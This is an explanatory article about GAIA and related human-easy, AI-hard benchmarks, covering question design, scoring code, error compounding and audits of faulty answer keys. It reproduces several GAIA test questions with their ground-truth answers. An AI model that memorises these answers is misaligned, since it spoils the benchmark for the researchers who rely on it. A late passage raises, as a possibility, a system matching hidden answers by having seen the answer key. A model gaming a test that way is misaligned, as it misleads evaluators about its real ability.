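# Benchmarks built to be easy for humans but hard for AI: GAIA and its successors

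## Why build tests that people pass and AI systems fail

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmark makers have mostly looked for tasks that are harder and harder for people, moving from school questions to university exams to research problems. A smaller group of benchmarks uses tasks that ordinary people complete easily but the AI systems of the day fail.

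GAIA, short for General AI Assistants, is the best known of these. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presented 466 questions. One of the simplest is, roughly, how many people actually enrolled in the clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients from January to May 2018, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The answer is 90. Finding it takes some patience but no medical training, because the enrollment figure is on the trial's page. A harder question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The reader has to identify the one who looks smaller, find the other members of that astronaut's NASA group, and work out which of those who flew spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes.

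People answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 15%, even with plugins that let it browse the web, read files and run code. It scored no more than 30% on the easiest questions and zero on the hardest.

By mid-2026, the best reported AI score on GAIA had passed the human score, and the same had happened on newer tests built on its principle. Some of the arguments for building these tests now look stronger than others.

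### Basic terms

GPT-4 with plugins was an early agent, meaning an AI model that takes a series of actions, such as searching, opening files or clicking, to finish a task. A tool is any software the agent can use while it works, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games on which the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. Its scores tripled when engineers changed only the harness, so that it kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long records of play. A benchmark result therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and is hard to interpret if the harness isn't reported.

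Mialon and colleagues published 166 of GAIA's questions with their answers as a validation set, so that developers could check their systems. They kept the answers to the other 300 private, as a hidden test set that is used for a public ranking. The ground truth is the answer that a benchmark's makers consider correct. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The human-model gap is the difference between that score and a model's, which was 77 percentage points for GAIA in 2023. Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that the benchmark can no longer be used to tell them apart.

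### Earlier tests of the same kind

Long before language models, researchers noticed that tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, since animals have had about a billion years to refine seeing and moving, while people have had perhaps 100,000 years to practise abstract thought. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but algorithms that mark out each cat in a photograph matched people only in the 2010s.

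In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues described CAPTCHAs as puzzles that a program generates, that most people pass and that current programs fail, so that a website can keep automated visitors out. The familiar version was a row of warped, overlapping letters, which people could read easily. Programs of the time could recognise a single clean letter but struggled to find where one letter ended and the next began. Von Ahn's group pointed out that even a broken CAPTCHA would be useful, because breaking it would mean that somebody had solved a hard problem in AI. That had happened by 2014, when Google researchers reported a neural network that read the hardest category of the company's own distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Websites moved on to picture puzzles and to tracking how visitors behave.

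The Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, moved the idea from vision to language. Each item asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. People get well over 90% of these right because they know how objects and containers behave. Programs failed because the grammar is the same in both versions and gives no clue. At a public contest in 2016, the best entry scored 58%, not far above guessing. Three years later, language models given extra training on WinoGrande, a larger collection of similar sentences, reached about 90%. But the paper "WinoGrande" suggested that associations between words might be giving many answers away, so high scores might not show common sense.

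HellaSwag, from 2019, is a multiple-choice test of picking the most sensible of four continuations of an everyday scene. People scored above 95%, while the best models scored below 50%. The test was hard for models partly because Rowan Zellers and colleagues had kept wrong endings that fooled the models of the day, a method called adversarial filtering that a later section covers. GPT-4 scored 95.3% in March 2023, eight months before GAIA appeared.

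*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), published the same year as HellaSwag, gave the approach its most developed theory. Chollet objected that AI researchers measured skill at particular tasks, which developers can produce by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. A huge lookup table that stored a good move for every situation in a video game would play that game well but be useless at the next one. Chollet's real-world example was OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

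Chollet proposed measuring the efficiency of learning instead. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

where priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is what it takes in while learning, and generalization difficulty reflects how far the test situations go beyond what it has met. Two systems can thus show equal skill and differ widely in intelligence, because one needed far more help to get there.

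In his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), the solver infers a rule from about three examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles draw on a sense of objects, number and simple geometry that, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), children typically have before the age of four. They require no language or facts about the world. Machines failed the test for about five years because every puzzle had its own rule and memorised solutions did not transfer. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 98.5%. These scores have revived the old doubt about Winograd schemas, which *PotARCin* (2026) addresses by testing whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related cases.

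AI systems eventually passed all of these tests, most within a decade. The test designers were right that machines lacked something, but they were less justified when they assumed that a machine could pass only the way a person does.

### Exams that are hard for people

The other tradition works like an exam. MMLU, a benchmark from 2021, has more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many at professional level. Mialon and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it, compared with 34.5% for people without specialist training and an estimated 89.8% for experts. In the same year, GPT-4 was about 52 points ahead of ordinary people on MMLU and 77 points behind on GAIA. The groups of people and the conditions differed, but sampling could not explain a reversal that large.

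When models saturated MMLU, most benchmark makers responded with harder exams. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, contains about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to test the most advanced knowledge in their fields. The best models answered fewer than one in ten correctly at launch, and by that November Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5% without tools. Such a test is informative, but almost any individual person would fail it too, so a low score does not distinguish a model from a person.

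Greg Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs Chollet's tests. In a 2025 interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, he said the foundation requires that people can solve every benchmark it publishes, while other organisations set "Ph.D.-plus-plus" problems. He wanted to find out what a model still could not learn, and said he did not need a test to show that it had more knowledge than he did.

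### The case for easy questions

One argument for the principle is that it makes failures easier to diagnose. When a model misses an obscure chemistry question, it may lack a fact. In the clinical-trial question, an agent with a browser can find the fact on a public website. If the agent still fails, the fault must lie in planning the search, reading the page or keeping track of the question. Chollet makes a stricter version of this argument, that a test should list all the knowledge it assumes and assume only what every person has, so that neither people nor AI systems can win on knowledge alone.

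A model can score below humans because of its harness, the software that runs it and connects it to tools, even when it has the ability being tested. In 2023, Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside AutoGPT, a program that let it choose its tools automatically, and it did worse on the easier questions than GPT-4 with no tools. The model was the same, so the drop didn't reflect a missing ability. The harness also explains OpenAI's tripled score in 2026. A human-model gap points to a missing ability only after someone has tried hard to rule out a clumsy setup, and the first published gap on a new benchmark usually comes before that work.

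Easy questions are also easy to mark. Mialon and colleagues ask who would grade a whole book written by an AI, or a mathematical solution that few people could have found. Another AI model could do the grading, but AI graders have biases, such as favoring whichever answer comes first, and a grader weaker than the model being tested is of little use. Each GAIA question has one short answer. A reader without special training can also follow the model's written steps and check whether it opened the right page and copied the right number. GAIA scores only the final answer, so a model that reaches it by a mistaken route still gets full marks. Mialon and colleagues left the steps out of the score because many routes can lead to the right answer and they saw no simple way to grade them.

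GAIA's answers are also hard to fake. Mialon and colleagues compare the benchmark to proof of work, a scheme from computer security in which a machine must solve a puzzle that takes effort to solve but almost none to check. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor devised an early form of it in the 1990s to deter junk mail. Senders would have to do a small computation for each message, which is negligible for one letter but a heavy burden for a million. Similarly, answering a GAIA question takes a chain of searching, reading and calculating, while checking the answer only requires comparing it with the ground truth. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing scores 25%, and bad reasoning can still lead to the right letter. A GAIA answer such as "White; 5876", from the astronaut question, is very hard to guess.

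The comparison is only partly right, because a proof-of-work system sets a new puzzle each time, so old solutions can't be reused, while GAIA's questions stay the same. Anyone who already has an answer can submit it without doing the work, and the checker cannot detect this. To reduce the risk, Mialon and colleagues chose answers that did not appear in plain text on the web, and suggested replacing broken questions and adding new ones every year. Even so, GPT-4 solved some of the browsing questions without a browser in 2023, mostly because it had memorised facts that it was supposed to find in the intermediate steps.

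The remaining argument is that people need reliable assistants. They can't leave an assistant unsupervised if it drafts an excellent legal memo and then copies the wrong figure from a web page. Long tasks make this worse because a model can seem competent at every part of an easy job and still fail the job as small error rates compound. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task correctly in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 90%.

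Mialon and colleagues distinguish partial automation, in which a system that errs even 1% of the time still needs a person watching it, from full automation, in which the system never errs and needs no supervision. They add that solving GAIA requires full automation, since the scoring allows no approximate answers. This overstates what GAIA can measure. It can reveal that an assistant is unreliable, but it is too small to show that one needs no supervision. The paper's human baseline is 92%, so a system can beat it and still get about one question in thirteen wrong. Even a perfect score on all 300 hidden questions would be consistent with a true error rate of about 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by 300).

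### Objections and replies

Critics of the principle start from the fact that "easy" means easy for humans. Erdil suggests that people judge a task's difficulty by how much the best performers outdo the typical one. Seeing and walking feel simple because natural selection has worked on those skills for so long that nearly everyone has them to about the same degree. Chess feels hard because some people are vastly better at it than others. On this account, how easy a task feels depends on human evolutionary history and has no fixed relation to how much computation or learning the task requires.

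Chollet accepts most of this and gives his own example. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. He thinks human intelligence is as specialised as the human body, which can climb Everest but would not survive on Venus.

Chollet replies that no neutral scale is available. The No Free Lunch theorem states that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Intelligence can therefore only mean ability over some chosen range of tasks, and Chollet argues that the range of human tasks is the only one researchers can currently approach in a meaningful way. He rejects proposals to rank all minds on one absolute scale, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence". His reply seems sufficient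 when the system being tested is an assistant that will do people's errands. It does not make human ease a general measure of difficulty, and Chollet does not claim that it does.

Practice, as well as evolution, can make a task easy for people, and GAIA's tasks depend on practice more than ARC's do. People have to learn how to search a government database or add up a spreadsheet. The Decoder's *GPT-4 fails at simple tasks that humans can easily solve* pointed out that all of GAIA's human testers had academic backgrounds, whereas 37.7% of Americans over 25 held a bachelor's degree in 2022. GAIA's tasks were therefore shown to be easy for educated people who were used to the web, though how much the degrees helped is unknown.

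Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, disputes the underlying paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He says nobody has ever tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, like measuring the brightness of an image, and many others are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, so they discuss only the tasks where people and machines differ, and among those, the tasks that are easy for one are necessarily hard for the other. Narayanan also argues that the paradox has no predictive power. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill machines lacked until deep learning changed that around 2012, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out before Moravec's book appeared.

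Benchmarks like GAIA are deliberately built from tasks on which people and AI perform differently. Mialon and colleagues looked for questions that were simple for people and challenging for current AI, so the 77-point gap partly reflects that selection and is not an estimate of how far machines trailed people on easy tasks in general. The principle behind these benchmarks requires only that people succeed and machines fail on some tasks, even if Moravec's paradox is not a law. Narayanan agrees that such tasks make "great tests for AI progress", since human performance proves that the skill is possible. But his criticism does rule out using the size of a gap to predict how long it will last.

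A different worry is that a system can fail these tests and still be extraordinarily capable, so a low score can badly understate its abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clear example. OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and with finishing the video game Pokémon FireRed. Yet in July 2026 ARC Prize listed the GPT-5.6 models at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that members of the public can work out for themselves. The listing does not state the harness.

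The foundation replies that it never offered such a summary. Kamradt calls the pattern "spiky intelligence", meaning great strength in some areas and surprising weakness in others, and the test targets the weak areas. The foundation partly agrees with OpenAI about the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives two scores for the next OpenAI model, 62.7% in a minimal harness that is the same for every company and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The foundation defends the minimal harness by arguing that a future general intelligence ought to manage with it, but now publishes both scores. That seems right, because the first allows a fair comparison between companies and the second is closer to what a customer would get.

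Finally, passing such a test is weaker evidence about a machine's general ability than failing it seemed to be. Chollet's favourite example is chess. In the 1970s the psychologist Allen Newell expected that a machine would need planning, learning and much else to play chess well, because people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without that generality. Machines may have a shortcut through a task that people solve with a general ability, and choosing questions that people find easy doesn't prevent this. Mialon and colleagues claimed more than they needed to. They held that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability, depends on showing an average person's robustness on such questions, and that a system that solved GAIA would "arguably" count as a competent general AI. Chollet was more careful in 2019. He called his hopes for ARC highly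 speculative, compared them with Newell's, and acknowledged as a weakness that nobody had shown that success on ARC predicted success at anything else.

The ARC Prize Foundation has remained cautious now that scores are high. It called the 99.9% score a milestone but declined to call the model an AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks. This position rests on Kamradt's 2025 definition, under which AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with problems that people can solve and AI cannot. By that definition, failing one benchmark is enough to show that a system falls short, but passing one shows only that the search for a harder problem has to continue. One drawback is that a system could outdo people at nearly everything and still not count as AGI because of one odd puzzle, so the verdict would depend on how hard the puzzle makers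 had looked.

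## How GAIA's questions were written and checked

Most of the work on GAIA went into making sure each question had exactly one correct answer. This lets a program mark the answers, but people first have to find ambiguities that a question's writer rarely notices. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took annotators about two hours, including checking and fixing it. That comes to a little over 900 hours for all 466 questions, or roughly half of one person's working year.

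### Writing a question

The team wrote some questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The annotators had to follow a list of requirements and write new questions rather than variations on the examples.

Every question, apart from self-contained puzzles, needed a source that settled the answer. This was usually a web page that seemed unlikely to disappear, such as a Wikipedia article or a scientific preprint, but it could also be a file attached to the question, like a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales. Mialon and colleagues set no fixed list of websites because they wanted variety and thought a fixed list would make memorising easier.

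The instructions suggested combining several sources for harder questions. This also helped meet the requirement that the answer should not appear in plain text anywhere on the internet. For example, one page shows the photograph of the two astronauts, and others list the members of each NASA group and their flights, but a solver has to combine them to find out who flew least.

The answer also had to stay the same over time, which is difficult when the source is a web page. Writers therefore put a date in the question, such as "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020" or "as of August 2023". Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of its articles, so a solver can open the page as it stood in 2020. A date helps much less on a site that overwrites its old pages.

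The remaining rules were that the answer had to be a number or a few words, a person had to be able to find it in a reasonable time, and the question had to be one that a helpful assistant might really be asked. The team later added a check of each website's robots.txt, a file in which the owner tells automated visitors which pages to stay out of, because an agent that obeyed it could not reach an answer on those pages.

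Finally, the writer answered the question and recorded the steps, tools and time it took. For the clinical-trial question, these were eight steps, one tool (a web browser) and eight minutes. According to these records, 355 of the 466 questions need web browsing, 154 need code or a calculator, 138 involve images, sound or video, and 129 require reading files such as PDFs and spreadsheets. Many questions need more than one of these. No question requires an agent to do more than click on a website. Mialon and colleagues left out tasks such as posting a comment or booking a meeting because testing agents on them would mean spamming real websites.

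### Checking a question

Two new annotators then independently answered each of 623 draft questions. Both matched the writer's answer on 55% of them, only one matched on 27%, and neither matched on 18%.

A mismatch can mean that the question is ambiguous, for example because it doesn't say which version of a page to use when different versions give different answers. It can also mean that a checker made a mistake. If one checker made a mistake but the other agreed with the writer, the team counted the question as valid. By that standard, 68% of the drafts were valid as first written. The team fixed the others where possible and dropped those it couldn't fix.

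The difference between 68% and 55% is the share of questions that passed with only one checker's agreement, about one in five of the valid questions. These numbers are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that disputed questions generally needed only a simple fix. If 68% of the 623 drafts were valid, that is about 424 questions, so only about 42 of the final 466 could have been repaired. Assuming the final set came entirely from these drafts, the team seems to have dropped the other 157.

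Questions that took more steps to answer failed the check more often. At the easiest of GAIA's three levels, 75% of drafts were valid, compared with 68% at the middle level and 47% at the hardest. Each extra step is another place where two careful readers can disagree. GAIA's 92% human score comes from the checkers' answers to the valid questions, and a later section examines it.

### The three levels

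GAIA sorts its questions by the number of steps and tools that the annotators used.

- **Level 1** (146 questions) generally needs at most one tool and no more than five steps.
- **Level 2** (245 questions) needs roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- **Level 3** (75 questions) can need any number of steps and tools.

These definitions are loose. The clinical-trial question is in Level 1 although its writer recorded eight steps. The count is also somewhat arbitrary, since the writer listed searching Google for "nih" and clicking the top result as separate steps, and an agent that went straight to the trial registry would need neither. Mialon and colleagues also say they might put a question with fewer than ten steps in Level 3 if it involved complicated web navigation.

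### Answer format and scoring

Under GAIA's standard prompt, the model must explain its thinking and then give a final answer in a set form. The answer must be a number, a few words, or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas or units, and text should have no articles or abbreviations, unless the question specifies otherwise.

The scoring rule is quasi exact match: an answer counts only if it equals the ground truth after the program removes small differences of format. The code, which the AI company Hugging Face hosts, treats numbers, lists and text differently. If the ground truth is a number, the code deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the model's answer and compares the values. If the ground truth contains a comma or semicolon, the code splits both answers into lists, which must have the same length and the same items in the same order. For other text, it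 ignores spaces, punctuation and capital letters. Some examples, using ground truths from the paper:

| Ground truth | Model's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 89706.00 | $89,706 | Right |
| +4.6 | 4.6% | Right |
| 90 | 90 participants | Wrong |
| Saint Petersburg | St. Petersburg | Wrong |
| orange, white | White, orange | Wrong |
| White; 5876 | White; 5,876 | Wrong |

Most of these verdicts are defensible, since the prompt or the question gives the required format. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a checklist for people who build tests of agents, also treats failure to follow a stated format as a real failure.

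The last row is harder to defend. When Mialon and colleagues first published the astronaut question in November 2023, it included an instruction to use commas as thousands separators. An agent that followed it would write "5,876", which the scoring code would split into "5" and "876" and mark wrong. The later conference version of the paper omits the instruction. A similar fault appears when the ground truth contains a comma. *GAIA validation split (nearai-bench packaging)*, NEAR AI's repackaged copy of the public questions, warns that the code treats "3,676" as a list of two items, so the plain number 3676 fails. NEAR AI still advises developers to keep the fault in their own scoring programs so that their results are comparable with published ones.

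GAIA gives no partial credit. Mialon and colleagues argue that it is robust to the randomness in models' output because only the final answer counts. Differences in wording therefore don't affect the score, but the answer itself can still change from one run to the next. In spring 2026, the makers of Leni, an AI agent for office work, ran it several times on the same 53 Level 1 questions. They report in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) that the four complete runs scored 44, 43, 43 and 43, but five questions changed between right and wrong in the two closest runs.

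### One question from each level

The Level 1 question asks for the actual enrollment in the trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients. Its writer found the US National Institutes of Health website through Google, searched it for "h pylori acne" and narrowed the results to clinical trials. The writer then opened the matching trial, checked that it ran from January to May 2018, and switched to a table view, which listed the actual enrollment as 90.

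A model can open a different trial on the same bacterium. It can take its number from a journal article, which may count only the patients who finished, or it can report the planned enrollment when the question specifies the actual one. Even with the right figure, it can lose the point by adding the word "participants".

The **Level 2** question comes with a picture of a pint of ice cream. The solver must work out how many percent its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. This means calculating the pint's butterfat content, opening the 2020 version of the article, comparing the two figures and rounding to one decimal place. The question states that the whole pint is ice cream, so the solver can ignore any mix-ins.

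A model can get this question wrong by misreading the picture or using today's Wikipedia article. The wording is also ambiguous. The federal minimum is 10% butterfat, so the ground truth of +4.6 seems to be the difference in percentage points for a pint with 14.6%. Someone who reasonably took "percent above" to mean relative to the standard would answer +46.0, since 14.6 is 46% more than 10, and would be marked wrong.

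The **Level 3** question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for January 21, 2006. It shows Alan Bean on the Moon, with Pete Conrad, who took the photograph, reflected in Bean's visor. Conrad is therefore the smaller figure. He belonged to NASA's second astronaut group, which had nine members. One of them, Elliot See, died before he could fly, and the question excludes anyone who never went to space. Of the other eight, Ed White spent the least time there. His only flight, Gemini 4, lasted 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes:

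4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876 minutes.

If a model takes Bean for the smaller astronaut, it will look up the third group, in which William Anders spent the least time in space of those who flew. It can then carry out every later step correctly and give a plausible answer in the right format. If it overlooks the instruction to exclude astronauts who never flew, it will answer See, with zero minutes. It can also make a mistake converting the time to minutes, the easiest step for a person with a calculator.

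### The 2023 results

Mialon and colleagues compared people with several versions of GPT-4 and with an ordinary search engine. They typed each question into the search engine and checked whether the first page of results was enough to work out the answer. Scores are percentages, and times are average minutes per question at Levels 1, 2 and 3.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per question |
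|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 6.8 / 10.5 / 17.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 0.65 / 0.53 / – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no tools | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.24 / 0.12 / – |
| GPT-4, no tools | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.19 / 0.15 / – |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.6 / 11.7 / – |
| Search engine | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 / – / – |

The search-engine row shows whether the question writers avoided answers that anyone could look up directly, as they were supposed to. They did for every question at Levels 2 and 3, but not for about 11 of the 146 questions at Level 1.

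The plugin scores overstate what GPT-4 could do as an independent agent, because people chose its tools. At the time, a ChatGPT user had to choose either a mode that ran code and read files or up to three third-party plugins. The researchers made this choice for each question, based on their best guess about which abilities it required. They call the result an "oracle" estimate, meaning what GPT-4 might achieve if it always picked the right tools. Nobody can reproduce it exactly, because plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store.

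AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 choose its own tools, is the fairer test of an agent working alone. In the paper's table, AutoGPT scored 14.4% at Level 1 and GPT-4 without plugins scored 9.1%, although the text calls AutoGPT's results disappointing by comparison even at that level. AutoGPT falls behind only at Level 2, where it answered one of 245 questions correctly. Over all 466 questions, both scored between 4% and 5%. AutoGPT's tools therefore added almost nothing to its overall score, and it took about as long as a person.

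The times are less reliable than the scores. The researchers timed the models they could run automatically once, on 20 questions, and intended only a rough comparison. Still, GPT-4 with plugins took well under a minute, while people took seven to ten minutes.

### Why many simple steps make a hard task

None of the steps in the astronaut question is difficult, but small error rates compound, as in the earlier ten-step example. In general, if each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For tasks of different lengths, this gives:

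| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 79% | 31% | 9% | 1% |

The last row uses a success rate of 79% per step because that nearly reproduces GPT-4's results with plugins. If Level 1 takes five steps, Level 2 ten and Level 3 twenty, which are round guesses compatible with the definitions, this rate predicts scores of 31%, 9% and 1%. The measured scores were 30.3%, 9.7% and 0%. Level 3 has 75 questions, so a 1% success rate would produce fewer than one correct answer on average. The match shows that a model can get most individual steps right and still score zero on the hardest questions, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 had a 79% success rate per step, because the step counts are guesses.

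The same formula does not fit the human scores. People scored 93.9% at Level 1, so with four times as many steps the formula gives 78% at Level 3 (0.939⁴), but they scored 87.3%. The checking procedure probably explains part of the gap, because the human score counts only answers to valid questions, and more than half of the Level 3 drafts were not valid. Another likely reason is that people notice when something has gone wrong and go back.

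Agents can do this too, so their steps are not really independent. One GAIA question is about the colour of the object that James Bond and Pussy Galore hide under at the end of *Goldfinger*. GPT-4 searched for the colour of the "object", read a page about the ending, then searched for the colour of the parachute and correctly answered "Orange, White". Leni, the office agent, changed its plan on about 38% of GAIA tasks, mostly because a source had failed.

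Recovery can be added to the formula. If an agent notices a share *c* of its errors and repairs a share *r* of those, its success rate per step rises from *p* to

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*.

If an agent gets 90% of steps right and catches and repairs half of its errors, its accuracy rises to 95% per step, and its chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 35% to 60%.

Errors seem to be harder to notice than to fix. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* found that on a separate benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, Leni's checking stage flagged only 8 of 40 wrong results, but the agent then repaired 6 of those 8. Those rates are for whole tasks, but if they applied to single steps, they would raise the ten-step figure only from 35% to 41%. Leni's makers expected checking to help more on longer tasks and at first believed their GAIA results confirmed this. After correcting an error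 in how they had combined scores from different runs, they found no clear difference and now call the prediction untested.

A mistake in reasoning often gives an agent no signal that something went wrong, whereas a failed web page returns an error message or an empty result. In one GAIA puzzle, the solver must identify the missing piece of a broken Rubik's cube from clues about which pieces have been found. GPT-4 restated the clues but answered red and yellow, a piece that the clues implied had been found. The correct answer was green and white.

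Errors also cluster, so the simple formula underestimates how many questions an agent completes. An agent that gets every step wrong on one in ten ten-step questions, and every step right on the rest, gets 90% of steps right and completes 90% of the questions. The formula predicts 35%. Missing tools cause this clustering, because an agent that can't process video fails on every video but may do well elsewhere. *OWL* (2025), a study of a system in which several agents share the work, attributed 32.7% of the errors on GAIA to limited tools, more than to any other cause.

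Recorded attempts confirm that an agent usually makes more than one mistake. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses 117 attempts at GAIA questions by an open-source research agent, in which experts had marked 570 errors, nearly five per attempt. They rated 270 as high-impact and 300 as medium or low. Many mistakes, such as a clumsy first search, waste time without making the answer wrong. An attempt that reaches the correct answer gets the same GAIA score whether it contains five such mistakes or none.

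### Limits that the authors admit

All of GAIA's questions are in standard English, and most rely on English web pages. Mialon and colleagues note that about 80% of the world's population does not speak English and that about half of the web is in other languages, so a high score is weak evidence of how well an assistant would serve non-English speakers.

GAIA does not grade a system's reasoning, but the researchers suggested that people or AI models could grade the steps later, and that this would be easier than usual because the grader would already know the correct answer. The field for a system's reasoning is still optional on GAIA's leaderboard page.

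Another drawback of unambiguous questions is that they sound unnatural. Few people asking an assistant about butterfat would specify the year of the Wikipedia article and the number of decimal places. Most would ask a vaguer question, and a good assistant would choose the most trustworthy source and cite it. GAIA can't test that, because a vague question has no single correct answer.

The limit that affects scores most is that web pages change or vanish. In 2023, Mialon and colleagues predicted that GAIA would decay for this reason, though they had found it robust in practice and expected their precautions to keep it useful until systems solved it. The two checkers could confirm that a question had one answer in 2023, but not that it would have the same answer in 2026.

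### Errors in the answer key

By 2025, users had opened several discussions on the dataset's Hugging Face page to report validation answers they believed were wrong. In July 2026, a developer using the name anivenu (2026) published an audit of all 165 tasks in the current validation set (the original paper counted 166) in *GAIA-Verified*. The developer found 27 defective tasks (16.4%), corrected wrong answers in nine, and removed the other 18, which could not be fixed, leaving 147.

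The audit gives four causes for the defects. In some tasks the answer was right when the annotator wrote it, but the page has since changed or disappeared. In others, a literal reading of the question gives a different answer from the recorded one. Some answers were wrong from the start. Two answers include an article such as "the", which GAIA's prompt forbids. The scoring code does not remove articles, so a model that followed the instructions could not pass those two tasks. Changed pages and question wording account for most of the defects, and annotator error for a minority.

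The wording cases are open to dispute. Mialon and colleagues expected some questions to be ambiguous to "a perfectly logical computer" but clear to people, and did not consider this a fault because an assistant should understand what people mean. That defence is fair when both checkers independently reached the recorded answer, but weaker for questions that passed with one checker's agreement. The audit is also one developer's judgment, though anivenu published the evidence for every verdict so others can check it.

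Other evidence makes a figure of this size believable. In *OWL*, 9.6% of the errors on GAIA came from ambiguity in the language or the question. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 23 failures on AssistantBench, another test that uses the live web, and found that five came from tasks that were broken for reasons such as dead search engines. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those that test agents and tool use. Some of these will be false alarms. When the researchers compared the tool's findings on one benchmark with repairs its maintainers had proposed independently, 58% matched closely, though the maintainers had not looked for every fault. In benchmarks that use simple,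 exact marking, as GAIA does, most faults were in the wording of the tasks.

Because 16.4% of the questions in the original validation set are defective, a system that answered every sound question correctly and missed all 27 defective ones would score 83.6%. To score higher, it would have to match the answer key on some of the defective questions. It can do that legitimately, for example by finding an archived copy of a changed page or guessing what the question's writer meant, but it can also do it by having seen the answer key.

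Outsiders can't audit the 300 hidden answers this way, but the same people wrote those questions at the same time and by the same procedure. If defects were as common there as in the public set, about 49 hidden answers would be faulty. The best score on GAIA's leaderboard in June 2026 was 93.36%, or about 20 wrong answers. Either the hidden set has far fewer defects than the public one, or that system matched many answers that a careful reader of today's web would not give.

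## Choosing the setting: live web, copied websites and whole computers

GAIA only asks agents to read, so it can use the live web. A useful assistant also has to buy things, post messages and delete files, and testing those abilities requires a place where the agent can do them safely. A live website is what the assistant would face at work, but its owner can redesign it at any time. A copied website or a virtual computer (a computer that runs as a program inside another) starts every run in the same state, and an order placed there by mistake has no real consequences. The drawback is that agents may learn the quirks of the copy.

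The choice of setting also affects scoring. If an agent only reads, a program can compare its answer with the correct one, but if the agent acts, the program has to inspect what changed, usually in the site's database or the computer's files. Benchmark makers can inspect the database of a copied shopping site, but not Amazon's.

### The live web

AssistantBench, which Ori Yoran and colleagues published in 2024, has 214 time-consuming web tasks. One is to work out which gyms near Tompkins Square Park in New York hold fitness classes before 7 a.m. The agent has to find the gyms on a map and then look up each timetable. As in GAIA, only the final answer is graded, but a partly correct one earns partial credit. No system scored above 26 points out of 100 at launch. Web agents of the time scored close to zero, and models that answered from memory did better but often invented facts. AssistantBench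 results are usually quoted without a human score.

Gyms change their timetables, so an answer that was correct in 2024 may be wrong now. GAIA has the same problem, and the audit of 23 failures described earlier found that outdated answers had already broken some AssistantBench tasks.

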